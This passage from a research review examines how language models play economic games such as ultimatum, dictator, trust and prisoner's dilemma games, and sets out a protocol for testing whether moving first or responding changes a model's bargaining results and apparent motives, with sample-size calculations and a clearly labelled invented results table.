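|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
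| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

In all of these games, the model chose before seeing anything the other players had done. The results for punishment were mixed. When the model was the victim, its punishment rate fell from 13% to 4% in the OpenAI pair, from 100% to 74% in the Google pair and from 90% to 79% in the DeepSeek pair. As bystanders, GPT-4o punished 98% of the time and o1 59%, while DeepSeek-R1 always punished.

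Reasoning did not consistently make responders accept less, which suggests that it doesn't simply make models more selfish. The average minimum in the ultimatum game fell from 10.0% for GPT-4o to 6.8% for o1, though the difference was not significant at the usual level. But it rose from 10.0% for DeepSeek-V3 to 21.9% for DeepSeek-R1, and it rose for Claude too. DeepSeek-R1's dictator gift of 27.6% was also close to the human average, so in these two games reasoning brought the model closer to people.

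These comparisons don't isolate reasoning equally well. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that older and newer models also differ in training data, size and safety training. The Claude comparison is cleaner because Li and Shirado switched extended thinking on and off in the same model. Claude's cooperation barely changed. Their GPT-4o comparison is also clean. When they had the model write out 15 reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. One of the model's plans included a step to ensure self-interest, although the instructions hadn't asked for that.

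Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar difference between model types in their repeated game, where players could contribute up to 20 tokens each round. The four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 on average, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. But more reasoning doesn't always lower contributions, even within one model. Contributions by o3-mini rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 as the researchers increased its reasoning effort from low to medium to high, although about 30% of its players were free riders at the high setting, compared with none at medium.

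Affonso later compared three pairs of models with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved strategic planning in all three, but its effect on cooperation depended on the developer. DeepSeek-R1 was more cooperative than DeepSeek-V3, while the two Gemini 2.5 Flash versions differed little. Affonso mostly used repeated games, where a player who plans ahead can have a reason to cooperate. In Li and Shirado's single games, a selfish player who planned correctly would defect. Better planning could therefore increase cooperation in repeated games and reduce it in single games, even if a model's values stayed the same.

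### Telling a model what to value

Researchers can also give a model explicit values and test whether it acts on them in both positions. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 ultimatum games over $10 with six models. They told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, and tried all nine pairings of first mover and responder. If the responder refused, the first mover could make a new offer, for up to five rounds in total.

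The models usually chose an opening strategy that matched their instructions. Greedy players chose a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, fair players a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless players a generous one in 740 of 899. But greedy first movers finished with 60–64% of the sum on average, less than the 70% or more that Yadav and colleagues expected greedy people to propose. Part of the gap may be because first movers could make concessions after a refusal, which would leave them with less than they first proposed.

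Responders also followed their instructions, but "selfless" is harder to interpret in that position. Yadav and colleagues counted it as consistent for a selfless responder to refuse a fair or favourable offer, because the next offer might leave more for the first mover. In a one-round game, the same refusal would help nobody. When selfless responders accepted offers they called unfavourable, they received an average of $4.37, close to half. Yadav and colleagues note that the prompt didn't specify for whom an offer had to be unfavourable.

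Two fair players always reached a deal. A greedy first mover and a selfless responder reached one 95% of the time, and two greedy players about 94% of the time. A selfless responder should have no reason to let talks fail, so even explicit instructions didn't make every model consistently selfless.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative prevents them from fully following extreme instructions. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this kind of training causes very generous offers. Yadav and colleagues did not compare the models with versions without this training, so their experiment can't confirm their explanation.

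### Are these norms?

Niszczota and Antoniou define a social norm as the most common judgement about which behaviour is appropriate. That differs from what people do, since someone can know a norm and break it. They illustrate the difference with a standard formula in which a player who gives c when the norm is c* loses

γ × (c* − c)²

where γ measures how much the player wants to follow the norm. A dictator with $100 who cares about money and this cost gives c* − 1/(2γ), provided the result isn't negative. A gift of $40 could come from a norm of $50 and a γ of 0.05, or from a norm of $45 and a γ of 0.1. Even a perfectly stable gift therefore doesn't tell us which norm a player has learned.

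The norm can also differ between positions. Niszczota and Antoniou describe two norms in the ultimatum game, one of making fair offers and another of refusing unfair ones. A model that offers half and accepts $1 might have learned both norms and followed only the first.

Models' judgments of people are more direct evidence of their norms than how they play. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models 43,200 descriptions of a person who either helped or refused to help someone else, and asked whether this made the person good or bad. Almost all the models agreed that helping someone with a good reputation is good and that refusing to help them is bad.

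The models disagreed about how to treat people with bad reputations. Most approved of helping them, but some also approved of refusing. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to a stricter rule, under which refusing to help someone with a bad reputation is good and helping them is bad. In a simulated population where reputations were public, that rule produced cooperation about 96% of the time, compared with about 51% for a rule that always approves of helping and disapproves of refusing. For reciprocity, this means that models that agree on rewarding kindness may still disagree on whether to punish unkindness.

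Some evidence suggests that models have stable dispositions. When Pires and colleagues added instructions, such as to imagine being in the other person's place, some models' judgements shifted considerably but stayed within the same broad type of norm. Abels and colleagues found that preferences and error rates fitted to a model's choices in one game helped predict its choices in others. The sum at stake and the types of player explained at least 84% of the variation in offers for four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models. Zhang and colleagues found that the same internal direction affected behaviour in several games.

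There is also strong evidence against treating a single test as a measure of a model's norms. Abels and colleagues measured preferences with 15 separate choice tests, ten established and five of their own, but the results didn't consistently predict how the models played in their games. DeepSeek-R1 gave 27.6% as dictator in Li and Shirado's experiment but almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, which took its instructions from a human experiment designed to encourage low offers. GPT-4o's minimum acceptable offer averaged 10 points out of 100 in Li and Shirado's test but was exactly $1 in all 100 runs of an earlier test.

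Small additions to the prompt can also change offers. Polachek and colleagues found that asking for human-like decisions raised ultimatum offers in seven of ten models. Telling a model that it already had 493 rupees lowered them in nine of ten, while initial wealth had no significant effect in the human experiment. Li and Shirado tested only English and warn that their results may not hold in other languages. Pires and colleagues found that judgements also varied among versions of Llama.

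A model can have norms and still be sensitive to context. People also offer less when they have earned the first move, and an adviser has a good reason to protect a client's money. But models also respond to changes that have no bearing on fairness, such as multiplying all payoffs by the same number, and this is harder to reconcile with a norm. For most of the behaviour in these games, "disposition" is therefore a safer word than "norm", and it should refer to a particular model version under particular instructions. It is more reasonable to call the models' near-agreement on how to treat people with good reputations a norm, but it concerns what models approve of in others, and they may not act on it themselves.

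## How should an evaluation vary who moves first?

A model may earn more when it opens because of its role, because it has the last word, or because of how its instructions are worded. To find out which, an evaluator has to change one thing at a time. The protocol below starts with bargaining over the used camera, then uses one-shot games to look for the motives behind any difference.

### Position and role

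The same model bargains in four conditions: as a seller who opens, a seller who responds, a buyer who opens and a buyer who responds. Everything else stays the same, including the reservation prices of $200 and $300, what each side knows and its instructions on how patient to be. Patience needs particular care because, in Liang and Xu's negotiations, stated patience accounted for 90% of the variation their design produced in surplus shares. Who opened, the models' capability and the level of demand together accounted for the other 10%.

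A fixed limit on offers also gives one position the last offer. If talks stop after six offers, the responder always makes the last one. The evaluator can allow six offers in half of the negotiations and seven in the other half, or end the talks at random with the same probability after each offer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) crossed role with position in this way in TERMS-Bench, a price-bargaining test of 13 models described in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. For each pairing of three kinds of market with six kinds of scripted counterpart, they ran 25 negotiations in each of the four conditions, or 1,800 per model. Every model faced the same reservation prices and random draws, so none could score higher by getting easier negotiations. To measure the effect of position precisely, an evaluator should also run each scenario twice, changing only who opens.

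In a chat, only a responder has read a message from the other side before making its first offer. To control for this, the evaluator can have the other side send a greeting with no offer in it before the model opens. If the greeting changes the model's opening offers, part of the difference between moving first and responding comes from who writes first rather than who makes the first offer.

### Order and information

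Two extra versions of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma separate the effect of acting later from the effect of knowing what the other player chose. In one, both players choose at the same time. In the other, the model learns that the other player has already chosen, but not which option they picked.

If the model cooperates 60% of the time in the simultaneous version and 50% of the time when it moves second without seeing the first move, the order alone has lowered cooperation by 10 percentage points. Any further change when the model sees the first move comes from that information. Shafir and Tversky's students cooperated less when they knew the other player's move, whether it was cooperation or defection, than when they didn't. If the model does the same, the cause is probably how it reasons under uncertainty.

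The simultaneous version also helps to explain why a model cooperates when it moves first. If the model cooperates just as often when both players move at once, its cooperation as first mover probably doesn't depend on expecting the other player to reciprocate.

In the simultaneous version of the camera sale, the buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the camera sells at the midpoint between the two.

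### Scripted first moves and live counterparts

We can compare models' replies only if they respond to the same moves. When the model sells the camera, a scripted buyer can open at $280 (generous), $250 (fair) or $210 (harsh), or at a random price between $201 and $299. The random prices show the price at which the model starts to refuse.

Scripting the opening offer can mean deceiving the responder about who chose it. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, note that experimental economists forbid telling a responder that the first mover made a choice it didn't make. An evaluator can avoid this deception by collecting opening offers from real players and reusing the ones that match the script. The evaluator can then truthfully tell the responder that another player chose the offer.

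A scripted counterpart can also hide part of the advantage of opening. If a model opens in TERMS-Bench and the counterpart neither accepts nor walks away, the counterpart draws its first price from the same distribution it would have used if it had opened. A bold opening offer therefore can't anchor the first counteroffer, although the model's later concessions can affect the prices that follow. The first-mover gap could be much smaller against this counterpart than against a person.

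After the scripted tests, the model should bargain with live counterparts: copies of itself, other developers' models and, if possible, people. It should face each one both as first mover and as responder, because the opponent can easily matter more than who moves first. When Liang and Xu had two developers' models swap the roles of buyer and seller, the division shifted by 7–18 percentage points.

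### Removing the reply and the intention

Cox's two controls for the trust game work for models too. The first removes the other side's reply. In the ultimatum game, this means taking away the veto, and the wording should change as little as possible. When Polachek and colleagues turned their ultimatum game into a dictator game, they kept the label "proposer" and called the other player a "receiver" instead of a "responder". For the trust game, Guan and colleagues ran a version in which the responder couldn't return anything.

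The evaluator can also ask first movers what reply they expect. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o in sequential prisoner's dilemmas with six sets of payoffs. In one of them, T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10. GPT-4o predicted that 63% of responders would return cooperation and 32% would cooperate after a defection. By that forecast, a first mover earns

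0.63 × 45 + 0.37 × 10 ≈ 32 points by cooperating

0.32 × 90 + 0.68 × 15 = 39 points by defecting

GPT-4o still cooperated first 94% of the time, so expecting a profitable reply doesn't explain its choice. The forecast may not have influenced the choice, since Lu and colleagues found that the model's stated beliefs often didn't match its actions.

Cox's other control removes the first mover's intention. The evaluator rolls a die to choose the first move and tells the model so, keeping the payoffs the same. None of the model experiments described so far included this control, and Lu and colleagues' results show why it would help.

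In the same game, GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time when the first mover had cooperated and 2% of the time when the first mover had defected. Altruism would produce the opposite pattern, because a responder who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 45 points to give the first mover only 35, while one who cooperates with a defector gives up 5 points to give the first mover 75.

Inequity aversion, however, can explain why a responder returns cooperation. It predicts this if the responder's aversion to being ahead is at least 45/80, or about 0.56, and Lu and colleagues estimated 0.61 for GPT-4o. Reciprocity explains the behavior equally well. An evaluation could distinguish the two by letting a die make the first move, because only a reciprocal responder would then change its replies.

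### Plans or direct replies

With direct replies, a responder sees one first move and answers it, while under the strategy method it plans an answer to every possible first move. Experimenters who work with people often choose the strategy method because some moves are rare. In one game that Brandts and Charness describe, only 5 of 66 first movers gave the responder a decision to make, so direct replies would have produced 5 observations instead of 66.

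An evaluator can show a model the same rare move hundreds of times at little cost, so this advantage matters much less. Direct replies are also closer to what an assistant does in a real negotiation. Direct replies should be the default, with the strategy method as a check.

For people, the choice between the strategy method and direct replies often makes no difference. Brandts and Charness reviewed 29 comparisons of the two and found no difference in 16, a difference in four and mixed results in nine. Differences were more common when people had only one or two choices to make. Every treatment effect found with the strategy method also appeared with direct replies.

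Punishment is the main exception. All five studies that measured punishment found less of it under the strategy method. In one, no responders paid a small cost to punish a selfish first move when they decided in advance, but 42% did when they had just seen the move. In an ultimatum game over 10 units, 39% of responders accepted an offer of 2 under the strategy method, but none accepted it when they had received the offer before deciding.

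The meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found the reverse for ultimatum games, with responders less willing to accept under the strategy method. The way responders are asked may explain the conflict. In a Blount and Bazerman experiment with $10 at stake, people who stated the smallest amount they would accept named $4.00 on average, while those who considered a list of specific offers one by one would accept as little as $2.33.

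*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports a more recent and much larger experiment, with over 8,000 people. Planning responses in advance, rather than responding after seeing the first move, didn't change how often people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. But those who planned ahead were less likely to reward defection or reject fair offers, which suggests they made fewer mistakes. Anwar and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two methods when the same people used both in a five-player dilemma.

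There seems to be little direct evidence on whether the two methods give the same results for models. Lu and colleagues used the strategy method, asking for the first move and both replies in a single answer. Averaged over the six sets of payoffs, GPT-4o cooperated first 97% of the time, returned cooperation 98% of the time and cooperated with defectors 2% of the time. The figures for people were 30%, 31% and 6%. A model that writes all three choices together may contrast its two replies more sharply than one that sees only a single move.

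Asking for a minimum acceptable offer is a shortcut that assumes a responder who accepts $20 also accepts $30. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) avoids this assumption by presenting every whole-dollar offer below half of the sum and asking the model to accept or reject each one. Corazzini and colleagues then turned such answers into a minimum by finding the lowest offer the model accepted more than half of the time.

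An evaluator who uses both methods should keep the incentives the same. According to *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method*, the two are strategically equivalent if their payoffs differ only by a constant multiple or a fixed amount. The prompt should state that only the reply to the actual first move will count.

### Keeping artefacts out

Each negotiation needs a new conversation, so that an offer the model made in one can't influence what it accepts in the next. Wang and colleagues recommend one continuing conversation for tasks with several questions, because it resembles what people experience in a laboratory. That makes sense for the rounds of a single negotiation, but continuing the conversation across negotiations would mix the effect of moving first or second with the effect of earlier negotiations.

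Fresh conversations also avoid a problem with human subjects, who may behave differently when they know they will play both positions. Brandts and Charness report conflicting results on whether playing both changes behavior, but in one trust experiment, people who knew they would play both trusted less and returned less. A model can play both without being given that information, provided the prompt doesn't mention the other position.

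Each game should also be run in a separate request. The 30 games that Ou and colleagues ran within one request provide less information than 30 independent games, because the model could see the earlier games while it wrote the later ones.

The labels on the options and their order can bias a model towards one choice. To offset this, *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) presents each of 144 games in four counterbalanced forms and averages the results. Answers also changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons when Wang and colleagues gave models a list of 21 amounts to choose from instead of letting them write any number. They recommend open-ended answers, the developer's default settings and no assigned persona. They also advise reporting how many answers were invalid, since a model that often fails to answer in one position could distort the comparison.

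New cover stories make it harder for a model to recognise a famous game, but they can accidentally change the game. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, had people and a language model write stories for several games. A prisoner's dilemma story has to preserve the incentives described earlier, and any gain a side makes by defecting has to come at the other's expense.

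This was hard to check. Other people and a model judged the finished stories and wrongly approved up to 85% of the faulty prisoner's dilemmas.

In their version of the ultimatum game, Chan and colleagues made only the responder lose money after a refusal, because they struggled to write plausible reasons why the first mover would lose any too. The responder can't punish the first mover by refusing, so a model that accepts a low offer in this version may still reject it in a true ultimatum game. In the camera sale, a refusal can end the talks because the buyer's train is leaving, and both sides then lose the deal.

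Finally, an evaluation needs several wordings of the same prompt, because changing the wording can change the model's apparent motive. GPT-4o looked like a conditional cooperator under the instructions Lu and colleagues wrote. When they used the exact text that human participants had received instead, it kept cooperating even after the first mover defected, which looked more like unconditional cooperation.

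### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what the comparison needs.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| First-mover gap | Average surplus share when the model opens, minus its average share when it responds in the same role |
| Cooperating first | Percentage of one-shot games in which the model cooperates as first mover |
| Reply difference | Cooperation rate after the other player cooperates, minus the rate after it defects |
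| Offer difference | The model's own ultimatum offer, minus the lowest offer it accepts |

The first-mover gap should be calculated over every negotiation in which a deal was possible, with failed ones counted as zero. Otherwise, a model that opens aggressively and often loses the sale would look better than it is. In TERMS-Bench, GLM-5.1 got 72% of the surplus in its completed deals and Claude Opus 4.6 got 70%, but Opus did slightly better overall because it reached more deals.

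To avoid a refusal, a model may offer more than it would itself accept, so an offer difference above zero isn't necessarily a double standard. Replacing the ultimatum offer with the model's gift as dictator removes this motive, because the recipient can't refuse the gift.

The reply difference is weak evidence about motive if the payoffs lead altruists and reciprocal players to reply alike. In the game above with T = 90, the two types reply differently.

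### How many negotiations?

The number of negotiations needed depends on how much the results vary and how small a gap the evaluator wants to detect. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6's average surplus share has a 95% margin of error of 1.4 points, based on 1,200 negotiations in which a deal was possible. That implies a standard deviation of about 25 points (1.4 ÷ 1.96 × √1,200).

Two conventional choices are also necessary. A significance level of 5% means that if there is no real gap, the evaluation will wrongly find one 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that if there is a gap of the chosen size, the evaluation will detect it 80% of the time. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

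negotiations per position = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

For a gap of 5 points, this is 2 × 7.84 × 25, or about 390 negotiations in each position. For a gap of 1.3 points, it is about 5,800. Rubinstein's formula predicts a gap of about 5 points when both agents have a discount factor of 0.9 and about 1.3 points when both have a discount factor of 0.975, so the evaluation needs more negotiations when the agents are more patient.

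In TERMS-Bench, each model has 600 negotiations as first mover and 600 as responder in which a deal is possible. That is enough to detect a gap of about 4 points between the two positions, but not a gap of 1 or 2.

Several details change these numbers:

- **Running each scenario in both positions can reduce them.** If a model's two results in the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, about 196 scenarios played twice are enough to detect a 5-point gap, for a total of 392 negotiations instead of 784.
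- **Repeating the same scenarios increases them.** Suppose the 390 negotiations consist of 39 scenarios played ten times each, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2. They then provide about as much information as 140 independent negotiations.
- **Comparing two gaps takes four times as many in total.** To detect a 5-point difference between the seller's gap and the buyer's, the evaluator needs about 780 negotiations in each of the four conditions.
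- **Yes-or-no choices vary more.** When a model cooperates about half of the time, the standard deviation is 50 points, so 390 games per condition can detect only a 10-point difference.

When a model bargains with a copy of itself, each negotiation produces one result for the opener and one for the responder. In a completed deal, one side's share determines the other's, so the evaluator should count the two results as one observation.

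Running the same prompt more times can't make up for testing too few prompts. GPT-4o always answered $1 to the ultimatum prompt, so another 100 runs would probably have added nothing, whereas new wordings and cover stories would have shown whether the answer was stable. The margin of error should reflect this too, which is why *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* calculates it by resampling whole games instead of individual answers.

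The evaluator should also name the main measure in advance, because even if position has no effect, 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one significant result on average.

### Reading a set of results

The table below shows invented results for one assistant in 400 negotiations or games per condition, across many scenarios and prompts. The prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The last column gives the difference between the two conditions and its 95% margin of error.

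| Test | One condition | The other condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus share as seller | Opens: 54% | Responds: 47% | 7 ± 3.5 |
| Surplus share as buyer | Opens: 49% | Responds: 46% | 3 ± 3.5 |
| Cooperation, other's move unknown | Moves first: 82% | Simultaneous: 80% | 2 ± 5 |
| Cooperation, other's move unknown | Moves second: 78% | Simultaneous: 80% | −2 ± 6 |
| Cooperation after a chosen move | Other cooperated: 85% | Other defected: 15% | 70 ± 5 |
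| Cooperation after a die picked the move | Cooperation: 80% | Defection: 45% | 35 ± 6 |
| Amount offered from $100 | Other can refuse: $45 | Other can't refuse: $30 | 15 ± 2 |
| Gift as dictator from $100 | Gift tripled: $31 | Ordinary gift: $30 | 1 ± 2 |
| Lowest offer accepted from $100 | One offer at a time: $25 | Asked for a minimum: $5 | 20 ± 3 |

The first-mover gap averages 5 points across the two roles, with a margin of error of about 2.5, so opening helps this assistant. The results don't show that opening helps it only as a seller. The seller's gap is significant and the buyer's isn't, but the two gaps differ by 4 points, with a margin of about 5.

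Moving first or second makes no clear difference to how often the assistant cooperates, as long as it doesn't know the other player's choice. The assistant also cooperates in 80% of one-round simultaneous games, where no reply is possible and a selfish player that understood the game would never cooperate. Getting a cooperative reply therefore can't be the main reason it cooperates when it moves first.

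When the assistant responds, its cooperation rate is 70 percentage points higher after the other player cooperates than after they defect. When a die picks the first move instead, the difference falls to 35 points. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so about half of the original difference depends on the other player having chosen the move. Reciprocity can explain that half, but inequity aversion can't, because it depends only on payoffs.

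Nearly all of the change comes after defection. The assistant cooperates with 15% of players who chose to defect and with 45% of those who defected because of a die roll. After cooperation, the rates are 85% and 80%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The results therefore show that the assistant punishes unkind choices, but they don't show that it rewards kind ones.

With these payoffs, a strong altruist would always cooperate after a defection and an inequity-averse player never would. The 45% could come from an assistant that cooperated 90% of the time with half of the prompts and never with the rest. The average would then describe neither half, so the evaluator should check each prompt separately.

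The assistant offers $15 more when the other player can refuse, so it seems to anticipate refusals. It still gives $30 when refusal is impossible. This looks more like a stock answer than altruism, because the assistant gives almost the same amount when each dollar is worth three to the recipient.

When the assistant receives one offer at a time, the lowest it accepts is $25. This is $20 below its own ultimatum offer and fairly similar to how people behave. When asked directly for its minimum, it says $5. An evaluator who relied only on that question would report an offer difference of $40 and conclude that the assistant makes fair offers but accepts almost anything.
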